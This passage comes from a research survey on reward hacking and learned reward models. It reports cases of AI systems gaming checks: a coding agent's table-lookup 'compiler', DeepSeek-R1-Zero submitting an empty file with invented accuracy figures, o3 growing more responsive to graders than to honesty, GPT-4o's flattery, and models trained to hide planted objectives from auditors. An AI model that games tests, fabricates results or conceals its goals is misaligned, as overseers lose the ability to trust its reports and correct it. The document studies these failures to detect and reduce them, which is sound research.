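That is the opposite of the 2022 finding. However, Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden tests as reward hacking, even though a model that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together also has a gap. Some of the cheating was unmistakable. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the test inputs in a table. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

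*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for clearer signs of cheating, such as answers copied from the test file or changes to the tests. It found no significant trend over time across all the models tested. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer and more capable ones cheated less. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the study can't rule out that cheating has only moved to harder tasks.

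Other evidence makes that quite plausible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games with built-in loopholes, and most of them cheated more as the games got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and building a data pipeline. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

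Greater ability seems to make a model better at finding loopholes, but also to make honest work easier, so the model has less to gain from exploiting them. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the task is for that model. Hacking may also require a minimum level of ability. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found little hacking by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and hacking appeared only in models that could also predict what the faulty evaluator would accept.

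Training probably matters at least as much as ability. In Thaman's tests, cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developer applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but then learned mostly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. In one task, R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

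The comparison points to reinforcement learning, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Each model also attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this literature, infers no general effect of model size, because the models in such comparisons also differ in training, prompts and tools.

### Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

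Developers rarely publish what went wrong with a reward in a released product. OpenAI has done so twice, and both cases concern the style of ChatGPT's answers.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", a rate per answer nearly 80 times that of the rest of its output.

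OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words. OpenAI didn't publish how much higher they scored or how it built the reward, which might have been a network trained on people's preferences or a language model that graded answers against a description of the style. The case therefore shows that a reward responded to something its designers hadn't intended, but not that a network had learned this from human judgements.

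OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI attributes this to generalisation during training and to the reuse of some of the model's answers as examples for later training. This reuse made phrases that the reward had already made common even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

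OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to its coding product. Correcting a reward therefore doesn't necessarily correct models that have already learned from it, directly or through another model's answers.

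The more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the assistant had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests and in trials with users, though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

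Users' ratings can be biased towards agreement, just like other preference data. Trials that measured success by users' approval were very unlikely to catch the problem, because they had the same bias as the reward.

### Models that aim at the grader

Answers that mentioned goblins and other creatures scored higher, so training made them more probable. The model didn't need to know anything about its reward for this to happen. A model can also learn to work out what the grader scores highly and act on that. The grader is whatever scores the answers, such as a reward model or a set of tests.

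Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In their example, a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may learn to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, without thinking about a grader, and a model that seeks reward may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

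A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which of these is happening. In Thaman's benchmark, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes with reward hacking, often presenting the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, point out that a model can also act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. They therefore changed those beliefs and measured whether the model's behaviour changed as well.

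They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses a style − how often the second copy uses it,

where the style is the one that the first copy's grader rewards. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about 0, and one that sides with OpenAI's leadership has a negative gap. Setting two authorities against each other matters because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's preference simply by assuming that the user shares it.

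The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. The training therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

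They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The documents described either a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing at any cost. Which grader they described made little difference for the early version but a large difference for the late version.

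The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. In the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The 33-point gap before this training suggests that gpt-oss-120b was already somewhat sensitive to graders. The gap rose far less in the model based on Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

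The o3 results come from one training run, and OpenAI had not yet given those versions the safety training that a released model receives. The results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not how much of it remains in the products people use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Højmark and colleagues cite, reports signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

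The distinction affects what a developer can do about a faulty reward. If a model has picked up a habit because the reward favoured it, a corrected reward can train the habit away, though copies of it may remain in other models' training data. If a model aims for the grader's approval, the same correction may only teach it that the grader has changed. It will then behave well wherever it expects the new grader to score it, and the developer can no longer infer from a good safety test score how it behaves elsewhere.

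## Finding out what a learned reward responds to

If a model behaves well only where it expects a grader to score it, developers can learn little from its test results about the reward that trained it. They can also examine the reward itself before training anything on it. If the reward is hand-written, they can read the formula. Most learned rewards are opaque, meaning that anyone with the network can compute its outputs but nobody can state or check the reasons for them.

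### Opacity, complexity and secrecy

A reward can be simple and still opaque. A small network may follow a rule that fits in one line, yet nobody can read that rule from its weights. A tax code is complex, but a patient reader can trace any tax bill back to the clauses behind it.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. OpenAI hasn't published the reward that favoured goblins, so outsiders can't test it. Even if OpenAI published the weights, the reward would still be opaque. Anyone can download Skywork-Reward, for example, but they can't tell from its weights why it gives a particular score.

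Partial identifiability is a limit of the data, and it is a separate problem from an unreadable network. Even if someone could read a learned reward completely, other rewards might fit the data equally well, and a network could remain unreadable even if the data determined its reward exactly. When several rewards fit the data, reading the learned one still helps, because a person who sees that it rewards confidence can object even if no comparison in the data could have ruled that out.

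### Whether rewards are easier to check than policies

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that a reward should be easier to understand than the policy trained on it. In an example they borrow from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict where you will end up, because the aim is much simpler than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect human aims to stay about as complex as they are now while agents' methods become more complicated, so the advantage of looking at the reward should grow.

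There are also practical reasons to examine the reward directly. When a policy behaves badly, the cause may be the reward or the training, and looking at the reward itself avoids confusing the two. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add that training a policy just to test a reward can be very resource-intensive.

The airport argument is about aims, but a learned reward is a network fitted to evidence about aims, and it can also contain part of the route. For example, potential shaping can add a bonus for turning left at the park gate without changing the best route. In the extreme case, shaping turns the reward into a score for how good each action is in the long run, and such a reward is as complicated as the policy.

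For text, a reward model may not be much simpler than the assistant it trains. It starts as a language model and can be as large as the assistant. To tell a sound proof from a flawed one, it needs much of the knowledge required to write the proof. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, notes that a reward model outputs one number instead of a score for each of some 50,000 tokens, and that its last layer fixes in advance which direction in the hidden vector matters. Both advantages simplify the last step of the computation, but the many layers before it are no simpler than an assistant's.

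### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

Michaud and colleagues tried three methods. Gradient saliency computes ∂R/∂x for every input x, which is how much the reward changes when that input changes slightly. In a weighted sum this is the input's weight, but in a network it holds only near the input values tested. For example, the formula for Binaryworld gives a reward of 0 for two blue cells and for any number close to two, so every gradient there is 0, even though two more blue cells would raise the reward to 1.

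An occlusion map shows the effect of larger changes. To make one, the researchers blur one patch of an image, record how much the reward changes, and repeat this across the image. The third method is to build an input by hand, perhaps one that could never occur in practice, and see how the network scores it. Researchers can use these inputs to test what the maps suggest about the reward.

The researchers gave the networks an easy task by training them directly on the true reward for moves made by an expert policy. In the first test, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal square at the top left or bottom right. The network receives one picture from before each move and one from after. The true reward is 1 if the agent now covers a square where the first picture shows a goal, and 0 otherwise, so computing it properly requires both pictures. But the saliency map showed that the network relied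 almost entirely on the second picture.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned reward had picked up a shortcut. When the agent reaches the goal, it hides the goal from view, so "no goal is visible" predicts the reward perfectly in this environment. They tested this guess with hand-made images.

| Situation after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covers the only goal | 1 | About 1 |
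| There is no goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| There are two goals, and the agent covers one | 1 | About 0 |
| There are many goals, and the agent covers one | 1 | Well below 0 |

The network had learned to penalise visible goals rather than to reward reaching them. This rule is easy to state, but nobody could have found it by inspecting the weights.

The second test used two Atari video games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the occlusion map showed that the reward depended mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates its display at the moment the player earns a point, so the network could predict the reward just by detecting that some pixels had changed. Breakout updates its display one step too late for the network to use this signal. When the researchers hid the score, the Breakout reward's outputs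 stayed the same, but the Seaquest reward's outputs became very noisy.

### When a flaw does not change behaviour

A developer would want to know about these clear faults, but they didn't predict how policies would behave. Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners of the grid and trained new policies. The faulty reward now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still best. The policies earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the true reward.

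The Atari results are even less clear. The table shows the true return of policies after ten million training steps. The learned rewards were all fitted with the score visible on screen.

| Game | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
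| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

With the learned rewards, hiding the score reduced the return by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout, although the occlusion maps suggested it would do more harm in Seaquest. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, which a fault in a learned reward can't explain. The agents may have used the score display themselves, or the training runs may have varied.

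Saliency methods treat every change in a learned reward's output equally, but behaviour depends on how the rewards for different options compare. Michaud and colleagues suggest building on measures such as EPIC, which ignore differences between reward functions that don't affect which behaviour is best.

The grid reward could still fail badly in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of 0. They could think of this case, which no test in the original grid would have revealed, because they had found the rule the learned reward follows.

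### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Many equivalent rewards lead to the same best behaviour, so Jenner and Gleave propose inspecting the simplest one. Their method takes a learned reward and searches for the potential shaping that makes it as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the resulting rewards, which is low if most moves have a reward near zero. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which is low if the reward varies smoothly. The method uses only the reward's outputs, so it works with any network.

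In the park, the shaped reward gave 5 for turning left and −6 on the first dirt square. If the search assigns that square a potential of −5, the two rewards become 0 and −1 again. The absolute values of the rewards along the left route then add up to 8 instead of 18, and the reward no longer appears to favor left turns.

On a 10 × 10 grid, the method worked well for rewards complicated by shaping. The researchers started with a reward of 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, then shaped it with random potentials. The search recovered something close to the original reward.

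The method worked less well for learned rewards. Simplification made the goal somewhat easier to see in rewards learned from preferences, but these rewards still looked very noisy. Rewards from adversarial IRL were further from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference. In a second task, driving a car up a steep hill, the method produced clean curves from shaped versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors.

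The hill task has infinitely many possible moves, so the researchers could plot rewards only along expert trajectories. A reward that is too high for something no expert does would look fine in such a plot. They also warn that equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to train on, so an agent might not reach the behaviour that the simplified version suggests.

Another way to simplify a learned reward is to fit a small decision tree to it and read the tree. Michaud and colleagues object that the tree only approximates the reward and may leave out the dangerous part.

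### How a sparse autoencoder splits a score

Plotting every reward is possible on a grid but not for text. Researchers instead look inside the reward model, at the hidden vector h from which it computes the score. A single entry of h rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

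Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and zᵢ is how active feature i is for this answer. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible. A common version keeps only the K largest activities and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary contains many more directions than h has entries, so each direction can specialise. To name a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common.

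The score is w·h plus a constant, so, as Nadaf writes out, it splits in the same way:

r ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + constant.

Suppose h is (4.2, −1.6) and w is (1, 2), so the score is 4.2 − 3.2 = 1. The dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8), and the autoencoder decomposes h into 3 times the first plus 2 times the third. Each unit of the first direction adds 1 to the score, and each unit of the third changes it by 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. If the first is active in passages with worked calculations and the third is active in insults, the answer gained 3 points for its calculations and lost 2 for its insults.

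Preference data alone can't distinguish a set of features from mixtures of them. Sparsity gives a reason to choose the set that describes most answers with few active features, but those features may not be the criteria people use.

### Building the features into the reward model

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the autoencoder into the reward model, a design they call SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, using about a billion tokens of web text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the layers above the middle, attached one weight to each feature, and trained the weights and the remaining layers on the Skywork preference data. The score is exactly the sum of each feature's activity times its weight.

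GPT-4o wrote the labels for the features. The table shows four of them, each with one of the passages that activated it.

| Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | A passage that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A remark that modular code is easier to maintain |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An offer to help with any further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
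| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Advice to delete the evidence of a theft |

The weights have the signs one would hope for, but the labels are imprecise. An offer of further help has little to do with ethics, and frugal living isn't offensive. The ethics feature may respond partly to the courteous tone chatbots use to decline requests, in which case its weight rewards that tone as well as ethics.

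SARM makes it easy to change one preference. The researchers picked the feature most closely tied to safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, scores for the correct answers to safety questions went up, and other scores hardly moved. The increase follows almost automatically from the formula, but the stability of the other scores is more informative because it means the feature was mostly inactive elsewhere.

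The readable design didn't reduce accuracy. The largest SARM model, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a Skywork model almost twice its size. A version whose autoencoder started from random weights scored 68.4%, so the pretrained features helped. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM scored highest among the models they compared, but their table doesn't include Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 84.1%.

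*SparseRM* (2025) uses a related design and finds a mix of features. Of the ten most important features in a test of truthfulness, four concerned whether a statement was correct, one concerned joking, and one concerned concluding or summarising statements.

### Switching off style features

Sun and colleagues developed SteerRM, which uses autoencoders to remove a formatting bias from existing reward models without further training. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. For each autoencoder feature, they measured how much more active it was in the formatted version and how consistent the difference was. They then selected the ten features with the strongest and most consistent differences. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set those ten features to zero and passed the reconstructed activity to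 the next layer.

On RM-Bench, this raised average accuracy across six reward models by 7.3 points on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It lowered accuracy on easy comparisons by 5.1 points, because formatting no longer helped identify the correct answer. The table compares this intervention with two cruder ones.

| Reward model | Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard |
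|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork-Reward | Ten features off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | Average difference between formatted and plain answers subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Tulu 3 | None | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu 3 | Its own ten features off | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork-Reward's ten features off | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

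Subtracting the average difference from the hidden vector, without an autoencoder, reversed the bias and damaged the rest of Skywork-Reward's scoring. Format and content evidently share directions in the raw vector, and the autoencoder separates them better. Using Skywork-Reward's features on Tulu 3 also did harm, although both models come from Llama 3.1. The features responded to formatting in both models, but Tulu 3 used them differently.

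Most of the bias remained even where the method worked. The average gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from about 42 points to 30. The elaborate answers in RM-Bench are also longer, and nobody had looked for features that respond to length. The same procedure worked for politeness, bringing Skywork-Reward back to 66.0% when the wrong answers contained polite phrases, about the level it had reached without those phrases.

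The method also covers only part of the network. Sun and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders fitted to the original Llama, and these reconstructed the reward models' activity well only in the first ten of 32 layers, probably because reward training had changed the later layers too much. This didn't matter for Markdown, since formatting features were concentrated in layers 1 to 3, but the method would miss a bias that forms near the output.

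### A contribution is not a cause

Judgements seem to form near the output in at least one of these models. Nadaf examined Skywork-Reward and a second reward model, ArmoRM, each on about 695 pairs of answers. Each layer adds something to the hidden vector, and multiplying each addition by w gives its contribution to the score. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network, and the last three layers made the largest contributions almost every time.

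Nadaf then tested whether these contributions show which components matter, using activation patching, which replaces one component's activity with its activity on the other answer and measures how much the score changes. The components with the largest contributions did not have the largest effects. For a pair about helpfulness, the three largest contributions in Skywork-Reward came from the last three layers (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), while the three largest patching effects came from the first two layers (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09). Across 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.45 for that pair. It averaged −0.26 over three pairs for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

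Nadaf's explanation is that other components can make up for a missing late one, while all later components depend on the early ones. The correlations come from one pair of answers for each of three topics, so the exact values mean little. A patching effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average gap between the two answers to a helpfulness question, so the swap probably put the network into a state that no real answer would produce. Replacing the first layer's activity is also nearly the same as replacing the text, so it is bound to change the score without revealing any particular criterion.

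For autoencoder features, the sum in the formula describes a score but does not predict what would happen if a feature changed. Nadaf proposed applying the formula to a trained autoencoder but had not yet done so. SARM avoids part of the problem because only the weights come after its features, so changing a feature's activity changes the score by exactly the amount the formula gives. This does not show what in the text activates the feature.

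Labels can be misleading here too. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of answers and added each to Skywork-Reward's hidden vector. The directions for confidence and hedging raised the score by nearly the same amount. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so the two directions probably share something that neither label describes.

### Explaining the data instead of the network

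In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) also use sparse autoencoders, but to explain the choices people made rather than to examine a reward model. For each pair of answers, they subtract a numerical summary of one text from that of the other, then train a small autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature, and a second one checks the description on new pairs. Finally, the researchers estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

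A dataset can measure a preference only if the answers in a pair differ in that respect. Developers can check for such differences before they pay raters to judge the answers. Raters for two datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The answers in one dataset came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. The answers in the other came from a single model that was asked for diverse values, and they differed more in content.

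Across seven datasets, the raters often wanted opposite things.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, released by Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
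| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

Developers often combine such datasets. A reward model trained on both LMArena and HH-RLHF would learn from contradictory preferences about refusals. LMArena's users voted against refusals so often that their votes favoured toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% without reducing general performance.

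On average, the features captured 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing when predicting people's choices. Where raters had written down their reasons, at least one active feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. That is good for such a short description, but a third of the reward model's advantage remains unexplained. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the results don't show how raters weigh style against correctness.

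A description of the data is also only indirect evidence about the network. The effects are correlations, so a reward model may fit the same choices using a different, correlated feature. It can also have preferences it did not learn from the data, such as the one for "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues traced to the base model.

### Audits with a planted flaw

All these methods have found something in real reward models or data, but nobody knows how much they missed. One way to find out is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

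*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), as summarised in *Diff Mining* (2026), did this as a game. Researchers trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They then trained it to hide these beliefs, and other researchers tried to discover them. *Diff Mining* looks for words that fine-tuning has made a model more likely to use. It found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs.

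In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country, in each of several copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Half the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to its behaviour, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

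The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model and use one other tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if at least one of them was right.

| Auditor's tool, in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model writes many prompts, and the audited model plays the user | 53.2% |
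| A second model writes many first words for the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Other tools that read or change the model's internal activity helped on some models trained on documents, but not on those trained on conversations. Tools could also produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes neglected the tool, failed to distinguish the relevant evidence from the rest of the output, or didn't form a guess from what it saw.

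The success of an audit depended as much on how the researchers had planted the flaw as on the tool. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits on one group of models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and then trained to conceal the flaw with the stronger of the two methods, it had almost no advantage over simply talking to the model. Real flaws in a reward reach an assistant through training on its own answers, which doesn't closely resemble either method of planting, so no single figure here applies to real flaws.

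The audited models in both tests were also language models that produce text, not reward models. A reward model produces scores instead of text, so an auditor can't interview it or have it continue a sentence. But it also can't conceal anything in conversation, and the auditor can have it score any text. The poor results of sparse autoencoders in *AuditBench* are therefore a warning about how agents use them, and weaker evidence about their value for reward models.

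### What a clean audit establishes

An audit is clean if it finds no fault. How much that is worth depends on how often the same audit would have found a fault that was there. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model has a flaw of the *AuditBench* kind or has none, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of flaws, the probability of a flaw after a clean audit is

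0.5 × 0.42 / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) = 0.30.

With conversation alone (35.5%), it would be 0.39, and at the best rate in the study (86.6%) it would be 0.12. A clean audit is evidence in each case, but much weaker evidence than "clean" suggests. The calculation also favours the audit, because Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent that a behaviour was there to find and let it guess ten times. The study therefore can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model or clear a faulty one. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which plants biases in medical models, is closer to a real audit because its auditor can conclude that a model is biased, that it is clean, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

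Testing one named feature can establish more. If a reward model gives each of hundreds of answers the same score with Markdown as without it, Markdown doesn't affect its scores for answers of that kind. The result doesn't cover untested features or other kinds of answers.

Automated searches have a similar limit, since they can only find patterns they can express. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the questions and answers of RewardBench 2 for surface patterns that distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were an almost certain sign of the correct answer, so a reward model could do well there just by scoring apologies highly. In the questions about precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the test. *UNMASK* notes that there may be no surface patterns in these questions, or that its search could not describe them.

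Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security, because the methods can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to. The inputs matter as much as the method. An audit that used only the recorded attempts could well have missed the problem with the reward that made a simulated robot arm spin.

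## Ways to reduce the risk of a wrong learned reward

Because an audit can miss a fault, developers also try to make faults rarer or less harmful. A penalty for moving away from the original policy limits how far an agent can exploit a wrong reward, but doesn't correct the reward. To address the reward itself, developers can remove features that shouldn't count, go back to features that people can read, or have the agent stay uncertain about the reward.

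### Treating a reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in answer to their lava example, treats a written reward as evidence about the true one, but only for the situations its designer had in mind. In their model, a designer whose true weights are w\* writes the weights w with probability

P(w | w\*) ∝ exp(β · w\*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ gives the average feature totals of the routes a robot takes in the training environment when it follows w, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Inverting this formula with Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

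In a training park without lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is 0. Each candidate's lava weight is multiplied by this 0, so candidates with lava weights of +5, 0 and −5 explain the written reward equally well.

A robot that maximizes its average return over the three candidate rewards would still cross the lava. A route over four lava squares has a return of 20, 0 or −20 depending on the candidate, for an average of 0, while the dirt detour has a return of −8 under all three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The robot then takes the detour, because the lava route's worst case is −20.

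Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant to every route's feature totals doesn't change which route is best on average, but it can change which has the best worst case. Measuring each route against the average feature totals from training worked best in the trials.

### Lava without a lava feature

The researchers counted how often a simulated robot drove onto lava. In one test, the robot had two sensors for identifying terrain, which always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The example of answers that were always both correct and confident has the same problem, but the robot handles it with caution instead of more data.

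A harder test removed the terrain labels. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, but 5% of the test squares were lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simple tests. Some of the linear rewards that fitted the training environment gave very low values to the unfamiliar numbers from lava squares, and the robot planned for the worst case among those rewards.

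All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended only on its output. The classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. Learned features carry the same risk, because being uncertain about the weights does little good if the network that computes the features misclassifies lava as the target.

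Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect robots will have to ask the designer instead, and Chen and colleagues' method of choosing which recordings to have judged is a step toward that. Inverse reward design also needs a candidate reward close to the true one, and the 2017 version considered only linear rewards. Strict worst-case planning would be hard to apply to a chat assistant, since nearly every long answer is new in some respect.

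### Ensembles and shared errors

Developers of reward models usually represent uncertainty with an ensemble of several reward models, whose scores they combine. They may take the average, or subtract a penalty when the scores disagree. If one model scores an answer too highly, lower scores from the others can offset the error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles the members shared a pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for reward training, while in others each member started from a separately pretrained language model. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the pick with the original policy's summary. The pick scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the ensemble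 that shared pretraining and 90% with the separately pretrained ensemble.

Neither kind of ensemble prevented reward hacking, because the members had all learned to overrate the same things and so could not correct one another's errors. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training against the ensemble with separate pretraining, about half of the assistant's answers contained one. Summaries also doubled in length.

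These were small models, but newer work finds the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with several models as evaluators. Late in training, the evaluators' combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much a shared error costs. If J judges each have an error variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the average error is

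σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging four independent judges would reduce the variance to a quarter of a single judge's. But in a test with reward models from three families, four judges reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent ones.

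Disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal the part of the error that all the judges share. If every judge scores long answers one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each mathematics question. Choosing by their average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge did on average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the questions. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not reliably improve on the average. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the gain might differ for a stronger one.

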